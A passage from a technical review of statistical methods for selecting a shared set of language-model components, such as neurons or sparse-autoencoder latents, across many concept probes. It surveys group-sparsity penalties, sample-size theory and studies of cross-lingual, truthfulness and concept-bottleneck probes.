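log(RSS / nT) + |C| (log n + 2 log d) / n

where n is the number of examples and d the number of candidate variables. With 1,000 examples and 49,152 latents, each extra component adds 0.0285 to the second term, so it has to reduce the total squared error by about 2.8% to pay for itself. Suppose that a latent predicts one concept out of a hundred perfectly and is useless for the others. If the errors are spread evenly over the concepts, it reduces the total by only 1%. Such a latent would not earn a place on its own, however good it is for its one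 concept.

Kolar and Xing then run a separate lasso for each output on the selected variables to find which ones that output depends on. Each lasso puts a smaller penalty on variables that had large coefficients in a preliminary fit. Kolar and Xing prove that, as the sample size grows, the selected set contains every relevant variable with probability approaching one. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that no variable is close to a linear combination of the others. SAE latents fit these assumptions poorly because they are zero on most inputs and may include near-copies of one another.

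The procedure also needs much less compute with least squares than with logistic probes. Choosing 50 out of 49,152 latents for a hundred logistic probes would take about 246 million fits if each candidate required retraining.

**A pooled ranking.** The cheapest option is to calculate a score for each component and concept, combine the scores over concepts, and keep the top k components. With the difference of means from the previous section, one version is

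score_j = √( Σ_t s_jt² )

where s_jt is the difference for component j on concept t. This is closely related to the joint penalty. When all weights are zero and each constant b_t matches the share of positives π_t, the gradient for probe t has size

|g_jt| = n_t π_t (1 − π_t) s_jt

where n_t is the number of examples. If all the datasets have the same size and balance, the component with the highest pooled score is therefore also the first to enter as λ falls from a high value. After that the methods diverge, because the ranking still scores components in isolation and so keeps near-copies.

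The method of combining scores across concepts also affects which components are selected. Suppose one component scores (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) on three concepts and another scores (0.55, 0, 0). The formula above ranks the first higher. Taking the maximum over concepts would rank the second higher, which would help keep private features but could fill the set with them.

**Shared gates.** Another option is to give each component a single learned multiplier, or gate, which all the probes share:

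p_t = σ( Σ_j V_jt a_j x_j + b_t )

Here a_j is the gate and V_jt is the weight behind it. If a_j is zero, no probe can use component j. With ordinary squared penalties, this method has the same optimum as the L2,1 penalty. Suppose training adds (λ/2)(Σ a_j² + Σ V_jt²) to the loss. The effective weights are W_jt = a_j V_jt, and the penalty for a given row W_j is smallest when a_j and the length of V_j both equal √‖W_j‖. That minimum is λ‖W_j‖, which is the row's L2,1 penalty.

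Alternating between training the gates and training the weights can be slow, because no component is exactly zero until the end. Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan timed a related method by Argyriou and colleagues, which alternates between updating the classifiers and updating one scale per variable. On a problem with two tasks, 500 variables and ten training examples, it took 3,486 seconds, while a solver that updates one row at a time took at most 71 seconds.

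A gate can also be the probability that a feature is included, like r_j in the latent-variable probe of Stańczak and colleagues, but with all concepts sharing the same probabilities instead of each having its own. In *Multitask Sparsity via Maximum Entropy Discrimination*, Jebara (2011) developed a probabilistic method in which several support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, learn a shared selection of features using only convex optimisation.

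### Scaling the components

Any penalty on weights depends on the units of the components. If one neuron's values are ten times smaller than another's, its weights must be ten times larger to have the same effect, which makes its penalty ten times larger too. The usual remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation. All probes must use the same divisor for a given component, calculated on their combined data, because otherwise the weights in a row are in different units and the row's length means little.

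Dividing each latent by its standard deviation can backfire with SAE latents. A latent that is active on one input in a thousand, always at strength 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.032. After scaling, its value is about 32 whenever it is active, so even a small weight has a large effect and the penalty hardly restrains it. Rare latents that happen to coincide with a few labels could then be selected. Dividing instead by the latent's typical activation on inputs where it is active avoids this. Another option is to ignore activation strength when selecting latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects latents for each task by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires, which doesn't depend on the latent's scale.

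### Weighting probes with unequal data

Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan sum the losses over all examples of all tasks and use a single λ, so tasks with more examples have more influence on the selection. Consider two balanced probes, the first with 10,000 examples and the second with 100. Suppose component A has a difference of means of 0.1 for the first probe, and component B has a difference of 1.0 for the second. The formula for g_jt above gives the following initial gradients.

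| Treatment of each probe's loss | Component A (10,000 examples) | Component B (100 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over examples | 250 | 25 |
| Average over examples | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Sum divided by √n | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Summing the losses favours A by a factor of ten, while averaging them favours B by the same factor. But the difference of means is ten times noisier for B, with 100 examples, than for A, with 10,000, so the evidence for the two components is about equally strong. Dividing each summed loss by √n gives them about equal weight.

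There is also an argument for plain sums, since they let us use concepts with many labels to find components for concepts with few. If a concept with few labels doesn't depend on those components, average accuracy could hide its probe's failure, so it is safer to report each probe's accuracy.

Class balance has a similar effect through the factor π(1 − π). The gradient for a probe with 1% positives is about 25 times smaller than for a balanced probe with the same number of examples and the same difference of means.

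### Choosing λ and refitting

The largest useful λ is the largest ‖g_j‖ when all the weights are zero, since no component is selected above it. For solvers that need a list of λ values, Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan use values equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, from this maximum down to 1/500 of it, and start each run from the previous solution. Their own algorithm moves the row with the largest gradient by a small step, lowers λ to match, and re-solves for the rows already in use. They fit on three quarters of the training data and choose the λ that performs best on the remaining quarter.

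That procedure finds the λ that gives the best predictions, which may keep far more components than the probes need. Plotting each probe's accuracy against the size of the union over the whole range of λ better shows how small a shared set can be. The same plot should include separately selected probes, so that the two methods can be compared at equal union size. Comparing them at an equal number of components per probe would almost guarantee that the joint method has the smaller union.

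The joint penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, sometimes drastically, as in the example above, where 0.4 became 0.054. The penalised probes may therefore be poor even when the selected components are good. As with the lasso, the usual remedy is to refit a probe for each concept on the selected set, without the joint penalty. Kolar and Xing refit with a separate lasso for each concept, which also shows which of the selected components each probe needs. Neither the selection nor the refit may use the test data.

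A monitoring system may need new probes later, after the shared set is in use. Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan point out that the old probes don't have to be retrained. It is enough to store the length r_j of each row and train the new probe with the penalty

λ Σ_j √( r_j² + w_j² )

If r_j is 1, a new weight of 0.1 adds 0.005λ to the penalty. On an unused component, the same weight adds 0.1λ, twenty times as much. The penalty therefore favors components already in use, but the new probe can still add an unused one if that improves its fit enough.

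### Language models

Two searches of preprints from mid-2024 onwards found no study that fits a joint penalty across a bank of concept probes in a language model. The searches didn't cover older papers or every name for the method, so such a study may exist. Recent work still selects components separately for each task. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the familiar set of 113 classification tasks and ranks components for each task by difference of means. It repeats this at every layer and reports the best layer for each task. A joint penalty would need one list of components for all tasks, either from a single layer or from several layers joined.

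The reason may be that most of these papers use probes to evaluate a dictionary, and the size of the union does not matter for that purpose. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a weight matrix for 113 probes on 49,152 latents has about 5.6 million entries, which is tiny compared with the model that produces the activations.

The L2,1 penalty does appear in recent work on SAEs, but there it applies to the activations of latents while the dictionary is being learned. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the problem that SAEs trained on images and text together often learn separate latents for each. They feed in an image and a matching text, giving activations z and z′, and add the penalty

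λ Σ_j √( z_j² + z′_j² )

to the reconstruction error. Each group contains the two activations of one latent, so the penalty encourages the image and the text to use the same latents. Together with random masking, this produced more latents that respond to both images and text, and fewer latents that never activate.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) groups the patches of an image instead. The method divides the image into regions based on the attention and distance between patches, then uses the L2,1 penalty to encourage the patches within a region to use the same latents. At one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, this raised the average overlap between latents and meaningful image regions from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match.

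*SharedSAE* (2026) gets a similar effect across several language models without a penalty. It normalises the models' activations on a common dictionary, adds them up, and keeps the K latents with the largest totals, so all the models use the same latents for a given input.

None of these methods uses concept labels or probe weights. They encourage "dog" to have the same latents in a photograph and a caption, or in two different models. But as with agreement across languages, "dog" and "past tense" could still share no latents. Liao and colleagues even add a second penalty, exclusive sparsity, to discourage different regions of an image from using the same latents.

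## How much overlap a joint penalty needs to pay off

Between 2008 and 2011, statisticians worked out when a joint penalty gains more by favoring shared components than it loses by missing private ones. Their results are for linear regression with T tasks. Each task has n examples, and its target is a weighted sum of s out of d candidate features, plus Gaussian noise. Most of the theorems give the n at which a method starts to find exactly the right features.

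### Two tasks and the two-thirds threshold

Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, studied the L1/L∞ penalty, which charges for the largest weight in each row of W. They considered two tasks with s features each and an overlap of α. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, with a separate sample for each task, and each shared feature has almost the same weight in both tasks, ignoring signs. Under these assumptions, the joint penalty succeeds with high probability if n is above

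(4 − 3α) s log(d − (2 − α)s)

and fails with high probability if n is below it. For two separate lassos the threshold is 2s log(d − s). The logarithms are almost equal when s is much smaller than d, so the methods break even when 4 − 3α = 2, at an overlap of two thirds.

| Overlap α | Separate lassos | L1/L∞, equal shared weights | L1/L∞, unequal shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
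| 0.2 | 2 | 3.4 | at least 3.6 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | at least 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | at least 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | at least 2 |

The entries are multiples of s log d. The joint penalty needs 70% more examples than separate lassos at 20% overlap, and 20% fewer at 80% overlap. If each task uses 20 of 49,152 latents, separate lassos need about 432 examples per task, while the joint penalty needs about 734 at 20% overlap and 346 at 80%. In simulations with up to 512 features, Negahban and Wainwright found that the switch from failure to success happened very close to the sample size the formula predicts.

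The factor 4 − 3α arises because the penalty pulls the selected weights towards zero, which leaves part of the target unexplained. In a finite sample, an irrelevant feature correlates slightly with the relevant ones by chance, so it can seem to explain some of that part. The variance of this false signal is proportional to the sum of the squared pulls, divided by n.

In a separate lasso, each of the s weights has a pull of 1 (in units of λ), so the sum is s. The joint penalty tests an irrelevant feature on the evidence from both tasks together, so the pulls in both tasks count. The 2(1 − α)s private features each contribute 1. On a shared feature with equal weights, the two tasks split a pull of 1 into halves, and the squares of the halves add up to ½. The αs shared features therefore contribute αs/2, and the total is

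2(1 − α)s + αs/2 = (4 − 3α)s / 2

The threshold is twice this total times the logarithm, just as the lasso's is twice s times the logarithm.

If the shared weights differ in size, the penalty puts its whole pull on the larger one, and each shared feature contributes 1 instead of ½. The last column of the table covers the case where every gap between shared weights is larger than λ. The joint penalty is then worse than separate lassos at every overlap below 100%. Concept probes are probably closer to this case, since a component can matter a lot for one concept and only a little for another.

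Measured overlaps in language models fall on both sides of two thirds, averaging about 20% in Stańczak and colleagues' work and 70% in Antverg and Belinkov's. Both figures are for one concept across languages, so they are only a rough guide to α for a bank of different probes.

### The L2,1 penalty is safer

The two-thirds threshold doesn't apply to the L2,1 penalty, which charges for the length of each row. Obozinski and colleagues analysed this penalty for tasks that all share the same inputs, as if every text in a corpus had a label for every concept. With independent standard normal inputs, the L2,1 penalty finds the union support S once n exceeds

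2ψ log(d − |S|)

To compute ψ, divide each non-zero row of W by its length, call the result Z, and take the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ.

When two tasks have overlap α and their shared weights have equal magnitude, each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is (1 − α)s + αs/2, or (1 − α/2)s. Each shared feature adds ½ to the off-diagonal entry if its two weights have the same sign, and subtracts ½ if they have opposite signs. If the signs match for half of the shared features, the off-diagonal entry is zero and the tasks need (2 − α)s log d examples. If they match for all of them, ψ is s and the tasks need 2s log d examples, the same as for separate lassos. The factor multiplying s log d is therefore between 1.8 and 2 at 20% overlap, and between 1.2 and 2 at 80%.

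Obozinski and colleagues prove more generally that if the relevant features are uncorrelated, the L2,1 penalty never needs more examples than separate lassos. With disjoint supports, both methods need the same number. The largest gain is a factor of T, which occurs when the tasks use the same features but the columns of Z are orthogonal and of equal length. Orthogonal columns require at least as many shared features as tasks, so a hundred probes that share 20 components could gain at most a factor of 20.

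Identical tasks with the same inputs gain nothing because an irrelevant feature has the same chance correlations in both, so the second task produces the same errors as the first. A second target averages out some noise, but in high dimensions the interference between features is the larger problem. Identical tasks halve the requirement in Negahban and Wainwright's analysis because they draw fresh inputs for each task. Most banks of probes resemble their setup in this respect, since each concept usually has its own texts.

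Correlated features can reverse the ranking of the joint penalty and separate lassos. Suppose two tasks use one feature each, and the two features have a correlation of ±0.9. The formula of Obozinski and colleagues then gives a ψ for the joint penalty 1.9 times that for separate lassos. They describe problems of this kind as arguably not generic. In simulations with a milder correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features, they saw the same pattern as with independent inputs.

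### Many tasks with the same support

Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2009), in *Taking Advantage of Sparsity in Multi-Task Learning*, asked what happens as the number of tasks grows. They assumed that all tasks use exactly the same s features. Their bound for the L2,1 penalty is on the average squared prediction error, which with high probability is at most

(64σ²/κ²) · (s/n) · (1 + A log d / √T), with A > 8

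Here σ is the noise level, and κ shrinks as the features get closer to being redundant. The last factor comes from not knowing which features matter. With 49,152 candidates and A = 8, it is about 87 for one task, 9.6 for a hundred and 1.9 for ten thousand, so the size of the dictionary hardly matters when there are enough tasks.

The constant in this bound is probably pessimistic. *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity* (2010) permits a smaller λ, which gives a corresponding factor of about 2.8 at a hundred tasks when the paper's confidence parameter q is 2.

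Lounici and colleagues also claim that their bound is better than the lasso's by at least a factor of T. This compares two upper bounds, and the lasso's is loose. If we apply the same lasso bound to each task separately, the factor of T disappears and only a logarithmic advantage remains. So there is a good case for pooling a hundred probes if they share a support, but pooling won't make them a hundred times more accurate.

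The advantage of a joint penalty also depends mostly on the assumption of a common support. In the more general setting of grouped variables, *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (Huang and Zhang, 2009) likewise found that the group lasso beats the lasso when the groups match the data, but has limitations when they don't.

### The dirty model

Real tasks may share some features and not others. In *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression*, Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi handle this by writing W as a sum of two matrices, W = B + P, and minimising

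Σ_t L_t(b_t + p_t) + λ_B Σ_j max_t |B_jt| + λ_P Σ_j Σ_t |P_jt|

where b_t and p_t are the columns for task t, and L_t is a squared error. B is the shared part, with few non-zero rows. P is the private part, with scattered entries.

For two tasks, when λ_B is between λ_P and 2λ_P, the smallest penalty from any split of a row is λ_P times the larger weight plus (λ_B − λ_P) times the smaller one, ignoring signs. The main theorem sets λ_B = √2 λ_P, so when both tasks use a feature, the smaller weight is penalized at 41% of the rate of the larger one. Separate lassos penalize both weights at the same rate, while the L1/L∞ penalty adds nothing for the smaller one.

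Under nearly the same assumptions as Negahban and Wainwright, the dirty model needs (2 − α)s log(d − (2 − α)s) examples. The factor 2 − α is 1.8 at 20% overlap and 1.2 at 80%. At every partial overlap, the model needs fewer examples than either the lasso or the L1/L∞ penalty. At two-thirds overlap, where the other two need equally many, it needs a third fewer. It matches the lasso at zero overlap and the L1/L∞ penalty at full overlap.

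Jalali and colleagues also tested it on images of handwritten digits, with 649 features and one classifier for each of the ten digits.

| Training images per digit | Error: dirty model | Error: L1/L∞ | Error: separate lassos | Union: dirty model | Union: L1/L∞ | Union: separate lassos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 171 | 170 | 123 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 226 | 217 | 173 |
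| 40 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 299 | 368 | 354 |

The dirty model had the lowest error each time, but separate lassos had the smallest union in the first two rows. Jalali and colleagues chose the penalties by cross-validation, which selects for accuracy, not a small union. The results therefore don't prove that joint selection needs more features for the same accuracy, but they do show that a joint penalty doesn't guarantee a smaller union. The dirty model's private part was tiny, with 18 of the 1,651 non-zero weights in the first row. The classes are mutually exclusive, as in the digit experiment of Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan, which encourages sharing.

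*A New Greedy Algorithm for Multiple Sparse Regression* (2012) builds a similar split step by step. Each step finds the single entry and the whole row of W that would reduce the total loss most, divides the row's reduction by a number between 1 and T, and adds whichever scores higher. With a divisor of ten, a row is added only if it reduces the loss more than ten times as much as the best single entry. The algorithm can therefore select a latent that predicts only one concept out of a hundred, which the simultaneous greedy method of Kolar and Xing might never select.

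### The sparse-group lasso

The sparse-group lasso keeps a single matrix and applies both kinds of penalty to it:

Σ_t L_t(w_t) + λ₁ Σ_j Σ_t |W_jt| + λ₂ Σ_j ‖W_j‖

Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, proposed this combination because the group lasso keeps every weight in a group it selects. For probes, the λ₂ term removes whole components, and the λ₁ term removes individual probes' weights on the components that remain. Setting λ₁ to zero gives the L2,1 penalty, and setting λ₂ to zero gives a separate lasso for each probe.

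A small example shows what each method recovers. Component 1 matters to both probes, component 2 only to the first, and component 3 to neither. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, each method just shrinks the least-squares weights. The L2,1 penalty has λ = 0.3, the sparse-group lasso has λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.15, and the dirty model has λ_B = 0.3 and λ_P = 0.2.

| Component | Least-squares weights | L2,1 | Sparse-group lasso | Dirty model, B + P |
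|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, −0.80) | (0.77, −0.61) | (0.73, −0.56) | (0.70, −0.70) + (0.10, 0) |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.03) | (0.60, 0) | (0, 0) + (0.70, 0) |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.05) | dropped | dropped | dropped |

All three methods find the correct union of two components. The L2,1 penalty leaves the second probe with a small, spurious weight on component 2. The other two methods remove it, so they also recover the support of each probe. The dirty model puts component 2 entirely in the private part. A component is private only if its row in B is zero and a single probe uses it. A non-zero entry in P is not enough, because component 1 has one too. Its weights differ in size, and P absorbs the difference.

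Both remedies keep a joint penalty from hiding private components, although neither makes the union smaller than the probes require. They are therefore better suited than a pure L2,1 penalty to measuring how much concepts share.

There is less evidence on how the sparse-group lasso compares with the group lasso. *Sparse Group Lasso* (2019) noted that, after years of successful use, it was still unclear how many examples the sparse-group lasso needs. *Proximal Iterative Hard Thresholding Algorithm for Sparse Group $\ell_0$-Regularized Optimization* (2025) cites a study by Vincent and Hansen in which the sparse-group lasso gave sparser classifiers than the group lasso.

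### From linear regression to concept probes

The thresholds above don't cover the logistic loss that concept probes use to predict yes-or-no labels. The difference in loss may not matter much for prediction, since Negahban and Wainwright cite a proof by Meier and colleagues that logistic regression with the L2,1 penalty can predict well in high dimensions. Finding the right components is harder because it requires stronger assumptions about the inputs, which activations are likely to violate.

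One condition is the irrepresentable condition. In a linear regression that predicts an irrelevant component from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1, by some margin γ. If an irrelevant component equals 0.6 times one relevant component plus 0.6 times another, plus something unrelated, the coefficients add up to 1.2 and the condition fails, even if the irrelevant component has a correlation of only 0.6 with each of the others. Obozinski and colleagues point out that without such a condition, the lasso can always be made to fail, however large the sample. Even when the condition holds, the number of examples their guarantee requires grows as 1/γ², so it is a hundred times larger for a margin of 0.1 than for a margin of 1.

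The general guarantees for the L1/L∞ penalty and the dirty model are even more demanding, because the sum of these coefficients over all tasks must still be below 1. With a hundred probes, the average per probe would have to be below 0.01.

To prove that their method selects the right features, Lounici and colleagues assume that no two features have a sample correlation above about 1/(7s). With 20 features, that limit is 0.007. In 432 examples, even independent features typically have sample correlations of around 0.05 by chance. Their bound on prediction error requires only the weaker condition that κ is positive.

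SAE latents are also far from normally distributed. A latent that is active on one input in a thousand has about a 65% chance of never being active in 432 random examples, and no method can select a latent that is inactive in every example. Choosing texts in which the concept is common helps if the latent tracks that concept.

Small datasets limit how many features a joint penalty can identify, even in the ideal case where two tasks share all their features with equal weights. Checkervarty's smallest training sets had 80 examples. With 80 examples and 49,152 candidate features, separate lassos could reliably identify only three features per task, and the L1/L∞ penalty about seven in the ideal case.

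Finally, the theorems assume that each task has one correct set of features. This may be false for concept probes, since grammaticality, for example, can be read from many different sets of neurons. A joint penalty that selects a different but equally good set fails by the theorems' standard, but that set may still be small, shared and good enough for monitoring. It wouldn't show that two concepts share components inside the model, though, because the penalty may have selected components that work well enough for both probes.

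## The case that many probes can use common components

Whether a joint penalty helps depends on how much the probes' components overlap. The main reason to expect a large overlap is that a language model has limited capacity. Suppose a model learns 37 languages that distinguish singular from plural. It could learn a separate plural detector for each language or a single one that works for all of them. The single detector uses less capacity, and text in any of the languages improves it, which helps most with languages that have little text. Training should therefore favour the single detector, and probes for grammatical number in different languages should select the same components.

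The argument also applies to different concepts if they share parts. If most concepts are combinations, like Gurnee and colleagues' example of a living female soccer player, a very large number of probes could use one set of reusable parts, even if no two probes need exactly the same combination.

Superposition weakens the argument, because a model that can store more directions than it has dimensions also has room for some duplicates. Reuse helps more when room is scarce, so small models should reuse directions more than large ones.

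### One concept in many languages

In 2022, Stańczak and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in three early multilingual models: multilingual BERT and the base and large versions of XLM-R. They used text in 43 languages, labelled for 14 grammatical categories such as number, tense and case. For each category in each language, they trained a latent-variable probe on the model's last layer and selected the 50 most informative neurons. No word appeared in both the training and test data, not even in another form, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising words.

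The overlap averages ten neurons, against 3.3 by chance in the two models with 768 neurons, but it varies widely between pairs of languages. The researchers therefore tested each pair separately. With 666 pairs for grammatical number, a few dozen could pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. To correct for this, the Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the pairs by how improbable their overlap is under random selection. The most improbable must have a probability below 0.05/666, the next below 0.05/665, and so on until one fails. This limits the risk of any false positive to 5%.

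The corrected test is strict enough that a pair of languages with the average overlap of ten neurons fails. Two random sets of 50 neurons, drawn from 768, share ten or more about once in 1,300 draws, but the first threshold for number is one in 13,320, so a pair must share about 12 to pass. The table gives the proportion of pairs that passed.

| Category | Pairs of languages | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
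|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| All 14 categories | 3,196 | 14% | 30% | 42% |

Categories with many possible values tended to overlap less, although number and person didn't follow this pattern. Overlap was higher between closely related languages and for languages with more text in the model's training data.

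Stańczak and colleagues also found less overlap in XLM-R-large than in XLM-R-base. They suggested that a smaller model has to compress more, which forces it to reuse abstractions. This is what the capacity argument predicts, but the evidence is mixed. XLM-R-large has 1,024 neurons in the layer, so random sets share only 2.4 of them instead of 3.3, and some of the drop in overlap could come from that alone. The share of significant pairs did fall in 11 of the 14 categories. But it rose steeply for number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs, and the total went up from 30% to 42%. (The lower chance level in the larger model also makes it easier for a pair to pass.)

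All these comparisons are within a single category. Some neurons must also appear in the supports of several categories because there are so few neurons. Judging from the numbers of pairs, there are about 253 probes per model. In multilingual BERT, these probes make 12,650 selections from 768 neurons, so the average neuron would be in about 16 supports even if the model reused nothing.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues asked the same question about two larger models, using SAE latents instead of neurons. The models were Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept and language, the researchers trained a logistic probe on the activation vectors after the middle layer, summed over all the tokens of a sentence. They also trained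 an SAE on the same layer of each model, with 32,768 latents, eight times the number of entries in the activation vector.

The probes read h, so the researchers had to work out how much each latent contributed to a probe's output. They compared a text in which the concept is present with a reference text in which it is absent, and estimated

effect of latent j ≈ (change in z_j between the texts) × (average slope of the probe's output with respect to z_j)

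The researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations to approximate how the probe's output would change if they replaced the latent's activation in one text with its activation in the other. A few latents accounted for most of the effect, and they kept the top 32 for each probe.

For the same concept in different languages, Brinkmann and colleagues found overlaps as high as 50%. They divide the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either set, so their percentages are lower than those of Stańczak and colleagues for the same amount of sharing. For two sets of 32, 50% means about 21 shared latents, or two thirds of each set, while random sets would share 0.03 on average. Two thirds is the break-even point for the L1/L∞ penalty with equal weights, so only the highest overlaps reach it. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that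 mark gender. The overlap between languages was similar in the two models, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

To test how much the probes depended on shared latents, the researchers ablated the multilingual ones, which they defined as latents in the top 32 for at least two languages. Ablating a latent removes its contribution to the activations. In Llama 3, this reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual latents reduced it to 64%, so these probes rely mostly on a small set of latents that many languages share.

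Some drop was inevitable, because the ablated latents were chosen from those with the most influence on these same probes. The small difference between 61% and 64% is more informative than either number alone. A more serious concern is that the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. On a measure of reconstruction quality where 100% is perfect, the SAE for Llama 3 scored 93% on English, 85% on Turkish and 81% on Chinese. If the SAEs have few latents for constructions that English lacks, the analysis would miss some language-specific components and overstate the sharing.

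Brinkmann and colleagues also compared different concepts, which is closer to the case of many unrelated probes. The sets of multilingual latents for two concept values, such as masculine gender and past tense, shared 13.9% of their latents on average. This is far above chance in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, but low for a joint penalty. At that overlap, the L1/L∞ penalty needs about 79% more examples than separate lassos, according to Negahban and Wainwright's formula.

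The average also includes some closely connected pairs, such as masculine gender and singular number, which had 40.6% in common. The researchers attribute this to words that mark both at once, such as the French pronoun "il". Summing activations over each sentence may also add to the overlap. Longer sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural, a past tense and a masculine noun, so latents that track length could help many of the probes. Probes for concepts outside grammar might have less in common.

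### One concept in many datasets

Truthfulness is a harder test for common components than number or gender, because a false summary and a false trivia answer have little in common on the surface. In 2024, truthfulness probes had a poor record on new kinds of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark. The probe reached 82% accuracy on held-out questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

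They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of TruthfulQA, and that more varied training data would reveal a common hyperplane, the boundary where a linear probe switches between true and false. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, and tested on the remaining three tasks: answering short questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences or stories.

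The probe read the outputs of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each head with the data from all the training tasks. For each of the 41 datasets, they kept the heads whose probes were most accurate, usually the best one or two. They then joined the outputs of all the selected heads into one input for the final probe. With one head per dataset, the final probe uses at most 41 heads, and fewer if several datasets share a best head. The method chose heads separately for each dataset and did not try to minimise the size of the combined set.

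| Method, Llama-2-7B-chat | Average accuracy on the three unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Thresholding the probability the model gives the answer | 60.9% |
| Logistic probe | 69.2% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% |

The difference-of-means probe's weights are the difference between the average activations for true and false examples. It did better in other models, with 73.9% in Llama-2-13B-chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7B. Adding training tasks improved accuracy on unseen tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the argument that labels from many sources help to identify what they have in common.

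A single probe that works on all 41 training datasets would be weak evidence of a common representation. Even if each dataset had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, a probe that summed them could still classify every dataset. Such a probe would fail on a new task with a new direction, so the result on unseen tasks matters most. It shows that some of what the probe learns carries over, but far from all of it. The logistic probe's accuracy rose about ten points, to 79.1%, when it could also train on examples from the test datasets.

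Some of what transfers between tasks might not be truthfulness. For many datasets that came without wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false ones. A probe could then do well by recognising the style of a language model, and this cue would transfer too. Style can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-of-means probe also reached 73% on Story Cloze, which comes with its own wrong endings. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour.

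A universal truthfulness probe would concern only one concept, as do the results across languages. Its universality is also disputed, since other work has found truthfulness probes with disjoint supports.

### Many classes reading from one pool

Concept bottleneck models resemble a bank of probes with a shared feature set. Such a model scores an input on a list of concepts that people can understand, then predicts the input's class from those scores alone, usually with a linear classifier. The weights for each class are like a probe, and the concepts are the features that all the classes share.

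Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select the pool from an SAE's latents. They begin with a "teacher", usually a small neural network that predicts the class from the activations of a frozen model. Each round of selection fits the teacher's outputs for all classes by least squares on the latents chosen so far. What the fit leaves unexplained forms a matrix R, with a row for each input and a column for each class. Each candidate latent then receives the score

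score_j = ‖z_jᵀR‖ / ‖z_j‖

where z_j lists the latent's activations on all the inputs. The numerator is a length taken across classes, like the length of a row in the joint penalty, so a latent can win by explaining a little about many classes. The method is therefore close to Kolar and Xing's simultaneous greedy selection, with classes in place of outputs.

The method differs from Kolar and Xing's procedure mainly in how it chooses candidates. After the first round, it takes the inputs with the largest remaining errors and finds the tokens or image regions that affect the teacher's output but not yet the classifier's. Only latents active in those tokens or regions can join the pool. This gives specialised latents a better chance of selection, because the search concentrates on inputs that the current pool handles badly. Selection stops when the classifier is close enough to the teacher or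 stops improving.

Two of the eight datasets contained text, and both used Gemma as the frozen model. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, an average of 94 latents gave an accuracy of 90.4%, the same as a linear probe on 31,477 latents. On PubMed-20k, which sorts sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, 100 latents reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for a probe on 25,893 latents. In both cases, accuracy was at most 0.2 points below the teacher's.

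However, these results don't show that the topics share latents, because four topics with 23 or 24 private latents each would also produce a pool of 94. The quality of the pool also depends on the teacher. When the teacher was a language model's own zero-shot answers, the method stopped at 23 latents and 43.8% accuracy on PubMed-20k, although a linear probe on all the active latents reached 70.9%.

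The image datasets have more classes, and there the numbers do imply sharing. The clearest case is *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026). They train an SAE on an image classifier and discard latents that are rarely active, as long as this has little effect on the classifier's predictions. GPT-4.1 names each remaining latent after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. The researchers merge latents with nearly identical names, have GPT-4.1 label about a thousand images for each concept, and train a layer of probes to predict those labels from the original activations. A final linear classifier, trained with an almost entirely L1 penalty, predicts the class from the concept scores.

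The table compares the pools. Stammer and colleagues measure the change in accuracy against their teacher, and De Santis and colleagues measure it against the original classifier.

| Source | Data | Classes | Size of pool | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | Text: news topics | 4 | 94 | −0.2 |
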